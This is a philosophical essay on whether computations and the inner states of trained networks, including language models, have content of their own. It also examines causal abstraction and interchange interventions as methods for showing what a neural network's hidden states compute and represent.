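Egan defends her account at length in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), where she holds that computational structures are as real as written texts or maps. Shagrir argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that indeterminacy threatens the combination of this realism with her view that content is only a gloss. If content helps to determine which function a system computes, then the computation is partly a gloss too.

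His example is a gate between two pressure sensors and a mechanical arm. The gate's output is high if at least one input is high. In the first set-up, pressure on a sensor produces a high voltage, and a high output moves the arm. In the second, pressure produces a low voltage, and a low output moves the arm.

| Pressure on the sensors | First set-up: inputs → output | Arm | Second set-up: inputs → output | Arm |
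|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| both | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

The gate works the same way in both set-ups. Yet it is natural to explain the first arm's movements by saying that the gate computes "or", and the second arm's by saying that it computes "and". Nothing inside the gate can make each explanation right in one set-up and wrong in the other. Shagrir argues that the difference arises because high inputs represent pressure in the first set-up and low inputs represent it in the second.

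He also considers the reply that a computational theory need not choose between "or" and "and". In that case, he says, mathematical content would not belong to the theory proper, and Egan would have to treat it as a gloss, as she does other content.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan agrees that something outside the gate makes the difference but denies that it has to do with content. How the gate responds to its inputs depends on its causal organisation. Which inputs it receives depends on the sensors, which is also a causal matter. We can also say that the voltages represent pressure, but this is a gloss on the causal facts and does not explain when the arm moves. She thinks that specifying what the gate does at each voltage fully determines its computational description.

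Egan is right that we can predict the arm's movements without mentioning content, because the table lists the voltages and movements for every case. But we cannot tell from a complete account of the gate's voltages whether it computes "or" or "and", because the account is the same in both set-ups. Egan cannot easily leave that choice open, because she says in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute* that a fully specified computational account must give both the abstract structure of the computation and the causal structure that realises it.

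She could say that the wiring determines what the gate computes. On this view, the gate computes "or" in the first set-up because pressure produces the same voltage that moves the arm when the gate outputs it. Shagrir replies to such answers that we can extend the indeterminacy to the whole system, which in the first set-up includes the arm and its sensors. The arm moves if there is pressure on the left or on the right, which sounds like "or". But it stays still only if there is no pressure on the left *and* none on the right. If we count the absence of pressure and the absence of movement as "true", the whole system computes "and", though the wiring is unchanged.

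Something must then determine that pressure, rather than its absence, is what counts. Shagrir can say that the inputs represent pressure. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf could say that the arm's function is to grip things when they touch it. Egan could say that we are interested in when the arm moves, but then the choice between "or" and "and" would reflect our interests, as she thinks the choice between edges and edgedows does.

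Shagrir has not shown that only content could settle the choice. If a voltage represents pressure as long as pressure causes the voltage and the voltage guides the arm, he and Egan are pointing to the same causal facts, and they disagree about whether those facts explain the movement because they are facts about content. If representing pressure requires something more, Shagrir has yet to say what that requirement adds to an explanation of the arm's movements. Neither of them tries the test Rescorla would apply, which is to change what the inputs represent while keeping every other cause of the movement the same.

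## Whether a trained model's states have content of their own

If Rescorla is right, what a machine's states represent can affect its later steps only if the machine has original intentionality. He told 3:16 that digital computers are a "paradigm" of derived intentionality, because their computation does not help generate the meaning of their states. He added that a really sophisticated robot might be different.

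Language models are hard to place in this scheme. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. After "The cat sat on the", a good model gives "mat" a much higher probability than "aardvark". As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the network turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer based on the earlier words. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions of the next word in a huge body of text. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and further adjustments make highly rated responses more likely.

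Suppose someone asks a model where to get a glass of water and it answers "the sink". English speakers gave the word "sink" its meaning, but the network passes through many inner states to produce that answer, and nobody gave each of those a meaning. Engineers chose the training text and method without deciding which pattern of activation would occur when the topic was water.

The model runs on an ordinary digital computer, which stores each activation as a string of bits. Those bits stand for a number such as 0.7 only because engineers adopted a convention for reading them, so their numerical content is derived, as Rescorla says. The convention doesn't determine whether a pattern of many such numbers is about water.

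### Functions acquired in training

In 1990 Stevan Harnad posed what he called the symbol grounding problem: how could the symbols in a computer program mean anything independently of the meanings in our heads? Someone with only a dictionary in a language they can't read faces a similar problem, because every word leads to more words. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about the vectors in a language model, and argue that some of these vectors are about things in the world.

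"Grounding" can mean several things, such as linking a word to sensory images, to other words or to a database. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the grounding problem concerns only referential grounding, the link between a representation and what it represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees but holds that the problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) puts more weight on relations between words. On this view, when people use words to refer to things, they leave traces in how the words relate to one another, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside a model.

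Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an inner state is about water only if it carries information about water, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and evolution, learning or training selected it because it carried that information. This history gives the state a function, which makes error possible. A heart fails to perform its function when it stops pumping, and a state whose function is to track water fails in a similar way when it occurs but water is not involved.

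A model trained only on text has never encountered a sink, but many of the people who wrote the text have. People also learn about quarks and ancient cities from books, so an indirect connection to a thing does not seem to prevent a state from being about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a text-only model, unlike a person, depends entirely on such indirect connections.

They rely mainly on fine-tuning to show that models have the right history. If raters reward factual accuracy, whether a response succeeds depends on how the world is, and training tends to keep the states that help the model get things right. They are more tentative about pre-training, which might be enough in a narrow domain such as a board game, where keeping track of the pieces helps a model predict legal moves.

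Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that fine-tuning could settle whether a model's states are about anything, even though pre-training gives the model most of its abilities. In their view, whether a system's states have content is a separate question from how impressive its abilities are. Many simple animals have states with content, and a system could produce impressive text without having such states.

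It is harder to say what the states are about. Many people believe that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds, which is false. Suppose a model completes "A goldfish's memory lasts" with "three seconds". This may be a successful prediction of what people write, so the state behind it may have the function of tracking what people say about goldfish rather than goldfish themselves. Fine-tuning for accuracy would make the answer a failure, but only if the raters knew it was false. We could say that the raters' job is to reward truth even when they make mistakes, but then the function seems to depend again on what the developers intended.

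Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly alien, since training may lead it to track features of the world that don't match human concepts. A state that people label "water" might then represent something that overlaps with water but isn't identical to it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a machine can have content of its own without a body, although Rescorla's remark about robots may suggest otherwise. Attaching a trained language model to a robot without further training adds nothing to what the model's states represent. But newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics are trained on images and language together with the robot's bodily states and movements, and this training keeps some of the model's states because they help the robot act successfully. This is close to Dretske's account of how the thirsty child learned.

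### Content from the surrounding community

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, think researchers who search a network's inner workings for its content are mostly looking in the wrong place. In their main example, Lucie applies for a mortgage, and a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550 out of 1,000. Another part of the system then turns her down, with no human directly involved.

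Lucie wants to know what makes 550 an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 connections, but this doesn't help. She points to a neuron in the middle whose output begins with 13,483, and the bank insists that this number doesn't mean anything by itself. The bank can also tell her that SmartCredit was trained to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

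Cappelen and Dever contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tests whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by every smaller number above 1. The program's output means "this number is prime" because of how the program arrives at it. Since nobody can explain the meaning of SmartCredit's output in a similar way, they recommend looking at its history and its place in a community. They compare content with the value of a banknote, which depends on what people do with banknotes and can't be discovered by examining the paper under a microscope.

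This is a form of externalism, but Cappelen and Dever think that existing versions fit human beings too closely. An externalist might say that a man's visual experience represents a snake partly because his ancestors had to avoid snakes, but SmartCredit has no ancestors. They therefore want to keep the general pattern of the theory and drop whatever is peculiar to people. They admit that it is easy to drop too much and be left with only the claim that content depends on some relation to the surroundings, which is hardly informative.

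Cappelen and Dever believe that human thoughts get their content partly from the thinker's society and environment. If they are right, SmartCredit's content is not derived merely because it depends partly on things outside the system, despite the comparison with banknotes. On Rescorla's definition, whether content is derived depends on whether the system's own workings and history also contribute to it. SmartCredit's history does contribute, because training on the assessors' scores made it the network it is. On Speaks's stricter definition, however, SmartCredit's content is not original, because we have to explain it partly by what the assessors thought. A language model's content is not original on that definition either, because people wrote its training text to express their thoughts.

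### Five conditions on representation

Goldstein and Levinstein do not rely on a single theory. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representations:

1. The state carries information about the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. The state affects what the system does.
3. Its effects follow patterns familiar from ordinary reasoning.
4. Relations among the system's states mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.
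5. The state came about through a process of selection.

They apply the conditions to a model's activations, the temporary patterns that occur while it processes a piece of text, and not to the text it produces. They argue that language models meet all five, citing laboratory findings such as that models' vectors for colour words are related to each other somewhat like the colours people see. They note that evolution selects among random mutations, whereas a training algorithm moves the weights in a helpful direction. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes let us distinguish a state that is working normally from one that isn't.

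They also deny that a representation needs a direct causal link to what it represents. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm although neither causes the other. A sufficiently capable system that receives only text could form hypotheses about the world that produced the text, much as scientists do about things too small to see.

Goldstein and Levinstein's case that models have some content is fairly strong, but the five conditions need not all pick out the same content. A state might carry information about water, exist because it helps predict the word "water", and stand in relations that fit several liquids. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone does not settle what a state refers to. They also allow that a system can meet some of the conditions to a degree, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may do so.

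They are less sure that language models have beliefs and desires, which would require stable dispositions to act. Rescorla's example was about a thirsty woman's desire. A model could have states that represent water without wanting water or anything else. If such a state helps to produce the answer "the sink", its role may be quite different from that of the woman's desire.

### Meaning only for an interpreter

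Many people think that a machine's symbols mean something only to whoever reads them. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a highly intelligent octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, although it has never seen anything on land. When an islander describes a new catapult, the octopus cannot connect the word to anything. Goldstein and Levinstein find it unclear whether the octopus represents the catapult, because the story doesn't describe what happens inside the octopus.

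*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the words language models produce have no meaning. "Bank" can mean a place for money or the side of a river, and the speaker's intentions are needed to settle which meaning is correct. Language models, according to the paper, lack the attitudes that would settle this. Cappelen and Dever could reply that a community's practices can give words a meaning even when the system producing them has no intentions of a human kind. Someone who thinks that a model's inner states have content could also reply that those states settle which meaning of "bank" is correct. The argument therefore cannot simply assume that the inner states have no content.

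In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that computation itself depends on an interpreter. Physical quantities vary continuously, and on Lerchner's view an experiencing agent must sort them into a finite set of meaningful states. Lerchner therefore calls symbolic computation a "mapmaker-dependent description" rather than an intrinsic physical process. Lerchner uses this to argue that running a program cannot make a machine conscious, but it also seems to count against the idea that a machine has symbols with content of their own.

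The gate that computes "and" under one labelling and "or" under another gives Lerchner some support, since people have to choose the labels. But people don't choose which voltage differences affect the rest of the circuit. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory also lets us ask what information a network's physical state carries, and why training kept it, before we sort the states into symbols or decide which computation the network performs. Lerchner could be wrong about content even if he is right about consciousness.

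Wolfgang Stegemann put the objection more simply in a comment on a 2026 blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière. He wrote that "meaning enters the system from outside, through attribution" by the people who produce the text, set the training targets and interpret the results. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and he thought more complicated causal connections change nothing in principle.

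Only the last of these groups is interpreting the model. Someone who wrote about a kitchen sink in 2010 was not assigning a meaning to activations in a network that didn't yet exist. People who set a training target are not necessarily interpreting anything either. A sniffer dog's handlers decide which smell it should learn to find, but the dog's perception of the smell doesn't get its content from their interpretation of its brain. As for the thermometer, Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that some of a model's states represent things, and they deny that this is enough for understanding.

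Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, raised a more awkward question for Coelho Mollo and Millière. Engineers also tune the simple controllers that keep machines running steadily, such as a car's cruise control, until their inner states guide the machine successfully. If tuning gives a language model's states content of their own, it may do the same for a cruise control's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents speed in a very modest way. But then many ordinary devices have content of their own, and Rescorla's paradigm of derived intentionality covers fewer machines than he supposed.

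### Changing what the words mean

Suppose that English speakers agree tonight to exchange the meanings of "sink" and "refrigerator". If nobody retrains the model and someone asks it the same question tomorrow, then

answer(do("sink" means sink), *b*) = answer(do("sink" means refrigerator), *b*) = "the sink",

where *b* includes the model's weights and the wording of the question. The person who asked may now go to the wrong place, but the model's own processing is the same. All the theories above can accept this result. Even if a community gives the model's words a real meaning, that meaning makes no difference to which words the model produces once its weights and input are fixed.

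A model builds its answer one word at a time, and each new word becomes part of the input for the next. Some systems also keep notes in a file and read them later. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask which part of such a system has content: the model, the file or the whole system. Whatever the answer, a note's public meaning doesn't affect how the model processes it, just as the numbers that a calculator's symbols stand for don't affect how the calculator works. If the note reads "the user wants juice", the model will process those words in the same way even if English speakers now mean something else by them.

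The meanings of words did help to shape the network during training, through the people who understood the words and wrote the text, as the electrician's wiring shaped what the thermostat does. If "sink" and "refrigerator" had exchanged meanings a century ago, people would have written about filling glasses at the refrigerator, and a model trained on their text would probably have answered "the refrigerator".

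### Changing what the inner states represent

Suppose researchers label a pattern of activation "water" and then change the label to "orange juice". The network behaves as before. If a state means only what interpreters take it to mean, the researchers have changed its content without changing the network's behaviour, so content is causally irrelevant, as it is in a calculator. On the other theories, they have changed only the label, as the neuroscientist did by announcing that the woman's desire stood for juice. To change the content, they would have to change whatever it depends on.

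| What gives the state its content | Could the content change while the network stayed the same? | What would happen to the answers |
|---|---|---|
| an interpreter | yes, if someone relabelled the state | no change |
| partly the community (Cappelen and Dever) | yes, in a different community | no change |
| information and a history of selection (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | yes, with a different history | no change |
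| only how the state works in the network | no | they could change, because the network would have to change |

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random weights happen to match those of a trained model exactly. They hold that its states represent nothing, because it has no history of learning. It would still answer every question as the trained model does, so the two networks differ in content but not in behaviour, like the woman and her duplicate on Twin Earth.

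This case does not prove that content is irrelevant, since Rescorla needs only one kind of change in content to make a difference. Retraining a model so that a state came to track juice instead of water would probably change the model's answers. But it would also change the weights, and on this theory the weights alone do not determine the content. The vehicle objection therefore applies, as it did to wide content. So even if Coelho Mollo and Millière have shown that some of a model's content is original, they have not shown that it is causally relevant to what the model does now. They can more easily give content the role Dretske gave it, because what a state indicated during training helps explain why the model has that state today.

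SmartCredit raises the same difficulty. An identical network could exist in a society whose assessors were scoring something other than creditworthiness but happened to write down the same numbers. It would still give Lucie 550, and an identical automatic step would still turn her down. Cappelen and Dever allow that a system's inner state may partly determine content, and Rescorla would have to look for causal relevance in the part it determines.

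Rescorla's argument works best for the last row of the table. Suppose a state is about water partly because it occurs in response to talk of thirst and taps, combines with states about kitchens, and makes the answer "the sink" more likely. It is then hard to see how its content could change from water to orange juice without a change in how it works, much as Rescorla says of the woman's desire.

However, the model's state has fewer connections to the world than the woman's desire does. Her desire responds to seeing and drinking water, whereas a text-only model's state responds to words and leads to more words. The way the state works may rule out that it represents orange juice without settling whether it represents water or only what people write about water. The state can therefore be reinterpreted more freely than the woman's desire, but much less freely than a calculator's symbols.

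## Showing that an inner state of a network does computational work

If what a network's inner state represents depends on how the state works, researchers need a way to find out how it works. They can read every number in an artificial network and change any of them while it runs, which nobody can do with a brain. But we could not tell from a complete list of the activations behind the answer "the sink" whether any of them tracked water.

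In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard propose comparing the network with a simpler computation whose steps we already understand. They adopt Woodward's account of causal explanation, so the two must match in how they would respond to interventions as well as in their ordinary answers.

### A circuit for same and different

Their main example is a task that Premack introduced in 1983 to study how people and animals recognise relations. The subject sees two pairs of things and has to judge whether the relation within each pair, sameness or difference, is the same for both pairs. For two diamonds and two smiling faces, the answer is yes, because the things in each pair match. For a diamond with a square and a smile with a frown, it is also yes, because neither pair matches. For two diamonds and a smile with a frown, it is no, because only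 the diamonds match. Humans and chimpanzees have succeeded at this task, but pigeons and most other primates have not.

One way to do the task is to compare the things in each pair, then compare the results. A circuit can do this with four inputs, *A*₁ to *A*₄, each either 0 or 1. *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ and *A*₂ are equal and 0 if they differ. *B*₂ depends on *A*₃ and *A*₄ in the same way. The output *C* is 1, for "yes", if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal, and 0 otherwise.

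This description is a causal model with a rule for each variable. We intervene on a variable by replacing its rule with a constant. If we set *B*₂ to 0, it stays at 0 whatever *A*₃ and *A*₄ are, and *C* changes accordingly.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a small neural network that does the task. It has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units, and an output. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The units in the first hidden layer are

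*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁),

*h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

If the first pair matches, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are both zero, and if it doesn't, one of them is positive. Let *p* be *h*₁ + *h*₂, which is the size of the difference within the first pair, and let *q* be *h*₃ + *h*₄, the difference within the second. The next layer contains max(0, *p* − *q*), max(0, *q* − *p*), *p* and *q*. The last set of weights is 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

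*y* = max(0, |*p* − *q*| − 0.99*p* − 0.99*q*).

An output of zero counts as "yes" and anything higher as "no".

Without the minus signs on the 0.99 weights, two pairs that both differ would give 1.98, and the answer would wrongly be "no". If every input were 0 or 1, |*p* − *q*| alone would be enough. The subtraction is useful when objects can have other values, as they do in the fuller version of the example in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2023). If the differences within the pairs are 3 and 5, |*p* − *q*| is 2, but the subtraction brings the total below zero and the answer is correctly "yes". Subtracting the whole of each difference would wrongly make the output zero when one pair matched and the other didn't.

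### Swapping part of one run into another

The network and the circuit give the same answers, but so would a table listing the answer for every input. We can test whether *h*₃ and *h*₄ play the part of *B*₂ with an interchange intervention, in which we run the network on one input but set some of its units to the values they have on another.

For example, the input could be (1, 0, 1, 1), whose first pair differs and second pair matches, and the other input could be (0, 0, 1, 0), whose second pair differs.

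| | First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| (1, 0, 1, 1) with *h*₃ and *h*₄ from (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

Both inputs produce "no" on their own, so the swap cannot have simply copied the answer from the second input. The answer changes to "yes" because the units for both pairs are now in the state they take when the members of a pair differ. We can predict this from the circuit. If its input is (1, 0, 1, 1), *B*₁ is 0, and when we set *B*₂ to 0 as well, *C* becomes 1.

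The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if such predictions are always right. Let *L* be the detailed system and *H* the simpler one. Let τ translate states of *L* into states of *H*, and ω translate interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. The condition is that

τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*))

for every intervention *i* that has a translation. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate its state, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the circuit. In the example, *i* sets *h*₃ and *h*₄ to 1 and 0, and ω(*i*) sets *B*₂ to 0. There are 16 possible inputs, so there are 256 ways to swap the units for the second pair, and the circuit predicts the answer in all of them.

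The translation ignores some differences within the network. When the second pair differs, *h*₃ and *h*₄ can be 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, and *B*₂ is 0 either way. This is a small version of the idea that many neural patterns could carry the same desire. Replacing one pattern with the other doesn't change the answer, but replacing either with two zeros does.

### Networks that learned the task

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of this network to fit the circuit. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied networks that had learned the task from examples. They represented each object by a random list of numbers and trained a three-layer network. Its answers were all correct, even for objects that did not appear in the training examples.

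They then looked for parts of the network that behaved like *B*₁ and *B*₂ under interchange interventions. They measured interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the answer the simpler model predicts. Guessing would be right about half the time. They first tried assigning different groups of neurons to the two variables, but no grouping worked well.

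A network can contain the right variables without keeping them in separate neurons, as another of their examples shows. A network with two hidden units computes "and" for inputs of 0 and 1. The hidden units are

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂, *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and the answer is "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is more than 1.8. It is natural to guess that *h*₁ stands in for the first input. Run the network on (0, 1) and replace *h*₁ with its value for (1, 1), which is 0.60. The total is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "false", although it should be "true" if *h*₁ really stood in for the first input.

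The hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we treat *h*₁ and *h*₂ as coordinates on a plane and rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are *x*₁ and *x*₂. We can then swap the first new coordinate, return the axes to their original position and run the rest of the network. The total is 1.88, which gives the correct output, "true".

Geiger, Wu and colleagues used a learning algorithm to search for the rotation with the highest interchange intervention accuracy, without changing the network's weights. The table compares the accuracy of three ways of matching the network with the circuit.

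| What plays the part of *B*₁ and *B*₂ | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| best groups of neurons in a systematic search | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| groups of neurons closest to the best rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| directions after rotating the space (16 neurons, intervention size 8) | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

After rotation, the match in the first layer was perfect. These results are the best of three runs, and the researchers measured accuracy on the same data they had used to find the rotation. But a later replication on separate test data found the same fall in accuracy from the early layers to the last.

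They also tested a rival model whose only inner variable stored the identity of the first object, and its accuracy was about 0.5 in every layer. The part of the network that seemed to record whether the first pair matched might still have been storing the objects themselves, so they looked within that part for a record of the first object. Accuracy was again about 0.5, and they concluded that the network had learned an abstract relation of equality.

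The same check gave a different result for BERT, a language model that they trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because taxis are cars. The first match suggested that one part of the model represented whether the first word entailed the second. But that part divided almost perfectly into a record of one word and a record of the other, so it was storing the two words rather than the relation between them.

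### What the middle of the circuit represents

Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria, which Harding set out in 2023, for whether a state represents a property in a given task:

1. Information: the state carries information about the property.
2. Use: the system uses that information to do the task.
3. Misrepresentation: the state could represent the property wrongly.

Suppose *A*₃ and *A*₄ represent the expressions on two faces. *B*₂ is 1 exactly when the expressions match, so it carries information about whether they do. The circuit uses this information, because *C* depends on *B*₂. If both faces are smiling and we set *B*₂ to 0, *B*₂ misrepresents their expressions as different, and *C* is wrong too, as long as *B*₁ is right. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that *B*₂ represents sameness of expression, and that *h*₃ and *h*₄ together represent it in the network that implements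 the circuit.

On this account, swapping *h*₃ and *h*₄ changed what the network represented and thereby changed its answer. That seems to be the kind of intervention on content that Rescorla needs. However, the account assumes that the inputs and outputs already have content. Suppose that 1 stands for a smile at *A*₃ but a frown at *A*₄, and that people reverse the labels at *A*₂ in the same way. *B*₁ and *B*₂ are now each 1 when the things in its pair differ. The circuit still answers correctly every time, because it only has to compare *B*₁ with *B*₂. The same value of *B*₂ can therefore represent sameness or difference, depending on what the inputs represent. The swap shows that the difference between two inner states matters to the answer, but it does not by itself show what either state represents.

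Misrepresentation is also harder to establish in a trained network. Suppose a network matches the circuit except that one pair of different objects puts it into the state it normally enters for objects that are the same. We could naturally say that the network has misrepresented this pair. We could also describe a slightly different circuit, with a variable that is supposed to be 1 for matching objects and for this pair. That circuit fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network has made no mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons for preferring the original circuit: it is simpler, and a larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error to correct. Whichever reason we use, we can say that the network misrepresents the objects only if we prefer a description that fits its behaviour slightly less well.

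### When every network implements every algorithm

Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that simple accounts of implementation make implementation trivial. On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if we can match the states the system passes through with the computation's states. Suppose a computation goes from state S to state T and back to S, while a stone in the sun warms from 20 to 21 to 22 degrees. If we match 20 and 22 degrees with S and 21 with T, the stone has implemented the computation.

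Chalmers tried to block such arguments by requiring the system to match the computation on inputs it might have received, as well as those it did. He also divided the computation's state into components, each of which must correspond to a part of the system. Causal abstraction is a precise way to impose similar requirements. But it does not settle which translations between the system's states and the computation's states we should allow, and a translation can itself perform a surprising amount of the computation.

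Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a second circuit. One part, *D*₁, is 1 if the first pair matches. Another, *D*₂, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *D*₂. No part of this circuit is devoted to the second pair. But we can define a new variable that is 1 when *D*₁ and *D*₂ are equal, which happens exactly when the second pair matches. If we describe the circuit using *D*₁ and this new variable, we get the original circuit, which compares the two pairs separately. The interventions are awkward, though, because to imitate setting *B*₁ to 0, we have to fix *D*₁ at 0 and also rebuild *D*₂ so that it is 1 exactly when the second pair differs.

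*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a much more general result. Every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that does the task, provided we allow any one-to-one translation of the network's hidden states and make four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Different inputs must lead to different states in every layer, so that no information is lost. For each possible output, every layer must have states that would lead to it. The network must also be large enough, and suitably arranged, for the algorithm's variables to fit into it.

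The rough reason is that if a hidden state identifies the input exactly, a sufficiently complicated translation can work out the value the algorithm's inner variable would have for that input. After a swap, it can choose a hidden state that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The translation carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve its input and be able to give the answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. They do not discuss Putnam or Searle, but Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the theorem is a stronger version of the old triviality argument, because it applies even when the match must hold under interventions.

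The theorem establishes only that such translations exist, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried to find some. They returned to the same-or-different task but replaced the rotation with a reversible neural network, which can bend the space as well as turn it. The match was nearly perfect in all three layers of the trained network. In untrained networks with random weights, accuracy still exceeded 80 per cent.

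They obtained an even more striking result with language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a good model continues with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records the order of the two names. The researchers found translations under which this algorithm perfectly matched models with random weights, which could not do the task. In the same-or-different task, however, they did not find a suitable translation for the algorithm that stores the first object, although one should exist. Accuracy there stayed at about 50 per cent.

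Geiger, Wu and colleagues had already seen a hint of this problem when they tried to match their circuit to untrained networks. Rotation did not help with small networks, but accuracy rose as they made the hidden layer far larger than the input. A large enough random network contains many accidental structures that a learning algorithm can exploit.

This matters for content because Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a state's content depends partly on its role in an algorithm. If a random network implements every algorithm, its states have every role, and we could say they represent almost anything.

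### Which translations to allow

Researchers could allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the experiment with names, linear translations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's performance did. We might also expect linear translations to work because later neurons add up weighted inputs and can easily pick out information that lies along a direction.

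However, some networks do not store information in this way. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that a vector's direction recorded which symbol it was while its size recorded the symbol's position. A method restricted to linear translations would miss such variables, but an unrestricted one would find whatever we looked for. Sutter, Minder and colleagues, whose title refers to this dilemma, know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in exchange for accuracy, and recommend judging case by case.

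Linear translations can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine giving an ordinary language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. A rotation can combine the neuron's direction with another direction in the model that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

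For instance, suppose we describe each state by two numbers. The first comes from the idle neuron and is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. The second controls the verb, giving "is" below zero and "are" above it. "The man next to the counter" produces (−2, −1) and "The woman next to the counter" produces (2, −1), so the model continues both with "is". Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so that one of them runs in the direction (1, 1), and give the man's sentence the woman's position along that axis only. This adds 2 to both of his sentence's numbers, producing (0, 1), and the verb changes to "are". The swap makes it look as though the model uses gender to choose the verb, although the neuron that records gender has no effect on the verb.

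Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They also found parasite features in real models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for finding a variable the network really uses.

Another proposal uses content to rule out some translations. Rescorla holds that what a system represents can help determine which computation it implements, and Geiger, Harding and Icard mention views like his as a possible solution. But we would then need to know what the inner states represent before we knew which algorithm the network implements, so we could not also derive their content from their role in that algorithm. The content would have to come from somewhere else, such as the training history that Coelho Mollo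 and Millière describe.

Researchers could also require an explanation to do more than predict the correct answers after a swap. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation faithful to the extent that its steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. This rules out explanations that match only the inputs and outputs. But whether an activation matches a step depends on how we translate one into the other, so the problem returns. Their idea that good explanations compress what they explain is more helpful. If we count the translation as part of the explanation, a rotation adds little length to a short algorithm, while a translation that computes the answer for each input may be longer than a list of the answers. Still, two explanations could be equally short. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in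 *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that different algorithms can fit the same network.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. If someone wants to control one network on a fixed set of inputs, they see nothing wrong with an algorithm that predicts every intervention, however strange the translation. But they deny that every such algorithm explains the network well. We usually want to know what a system will do with inputs we have not tried, or after further training, and they think a good explanation should help us predict this.

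For example, if a child does the task with shapes and faces, we might suppose that she compares the two pairs and then compares the results. We would then expect her to do it with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she fails, her inner state represents at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general. Similarly, Huang and colleagues (2025) located variables in language models by linear translation and used them to predict how the models would do on new versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira.

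This test also exposes at least one of the suspicious translations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names. Its accuracy was low, apparently because it had memorised the names it was trained on. The same kind of translation did well on unseen sentences that reused familiar names, so the test inputs must be new in a relevant way.

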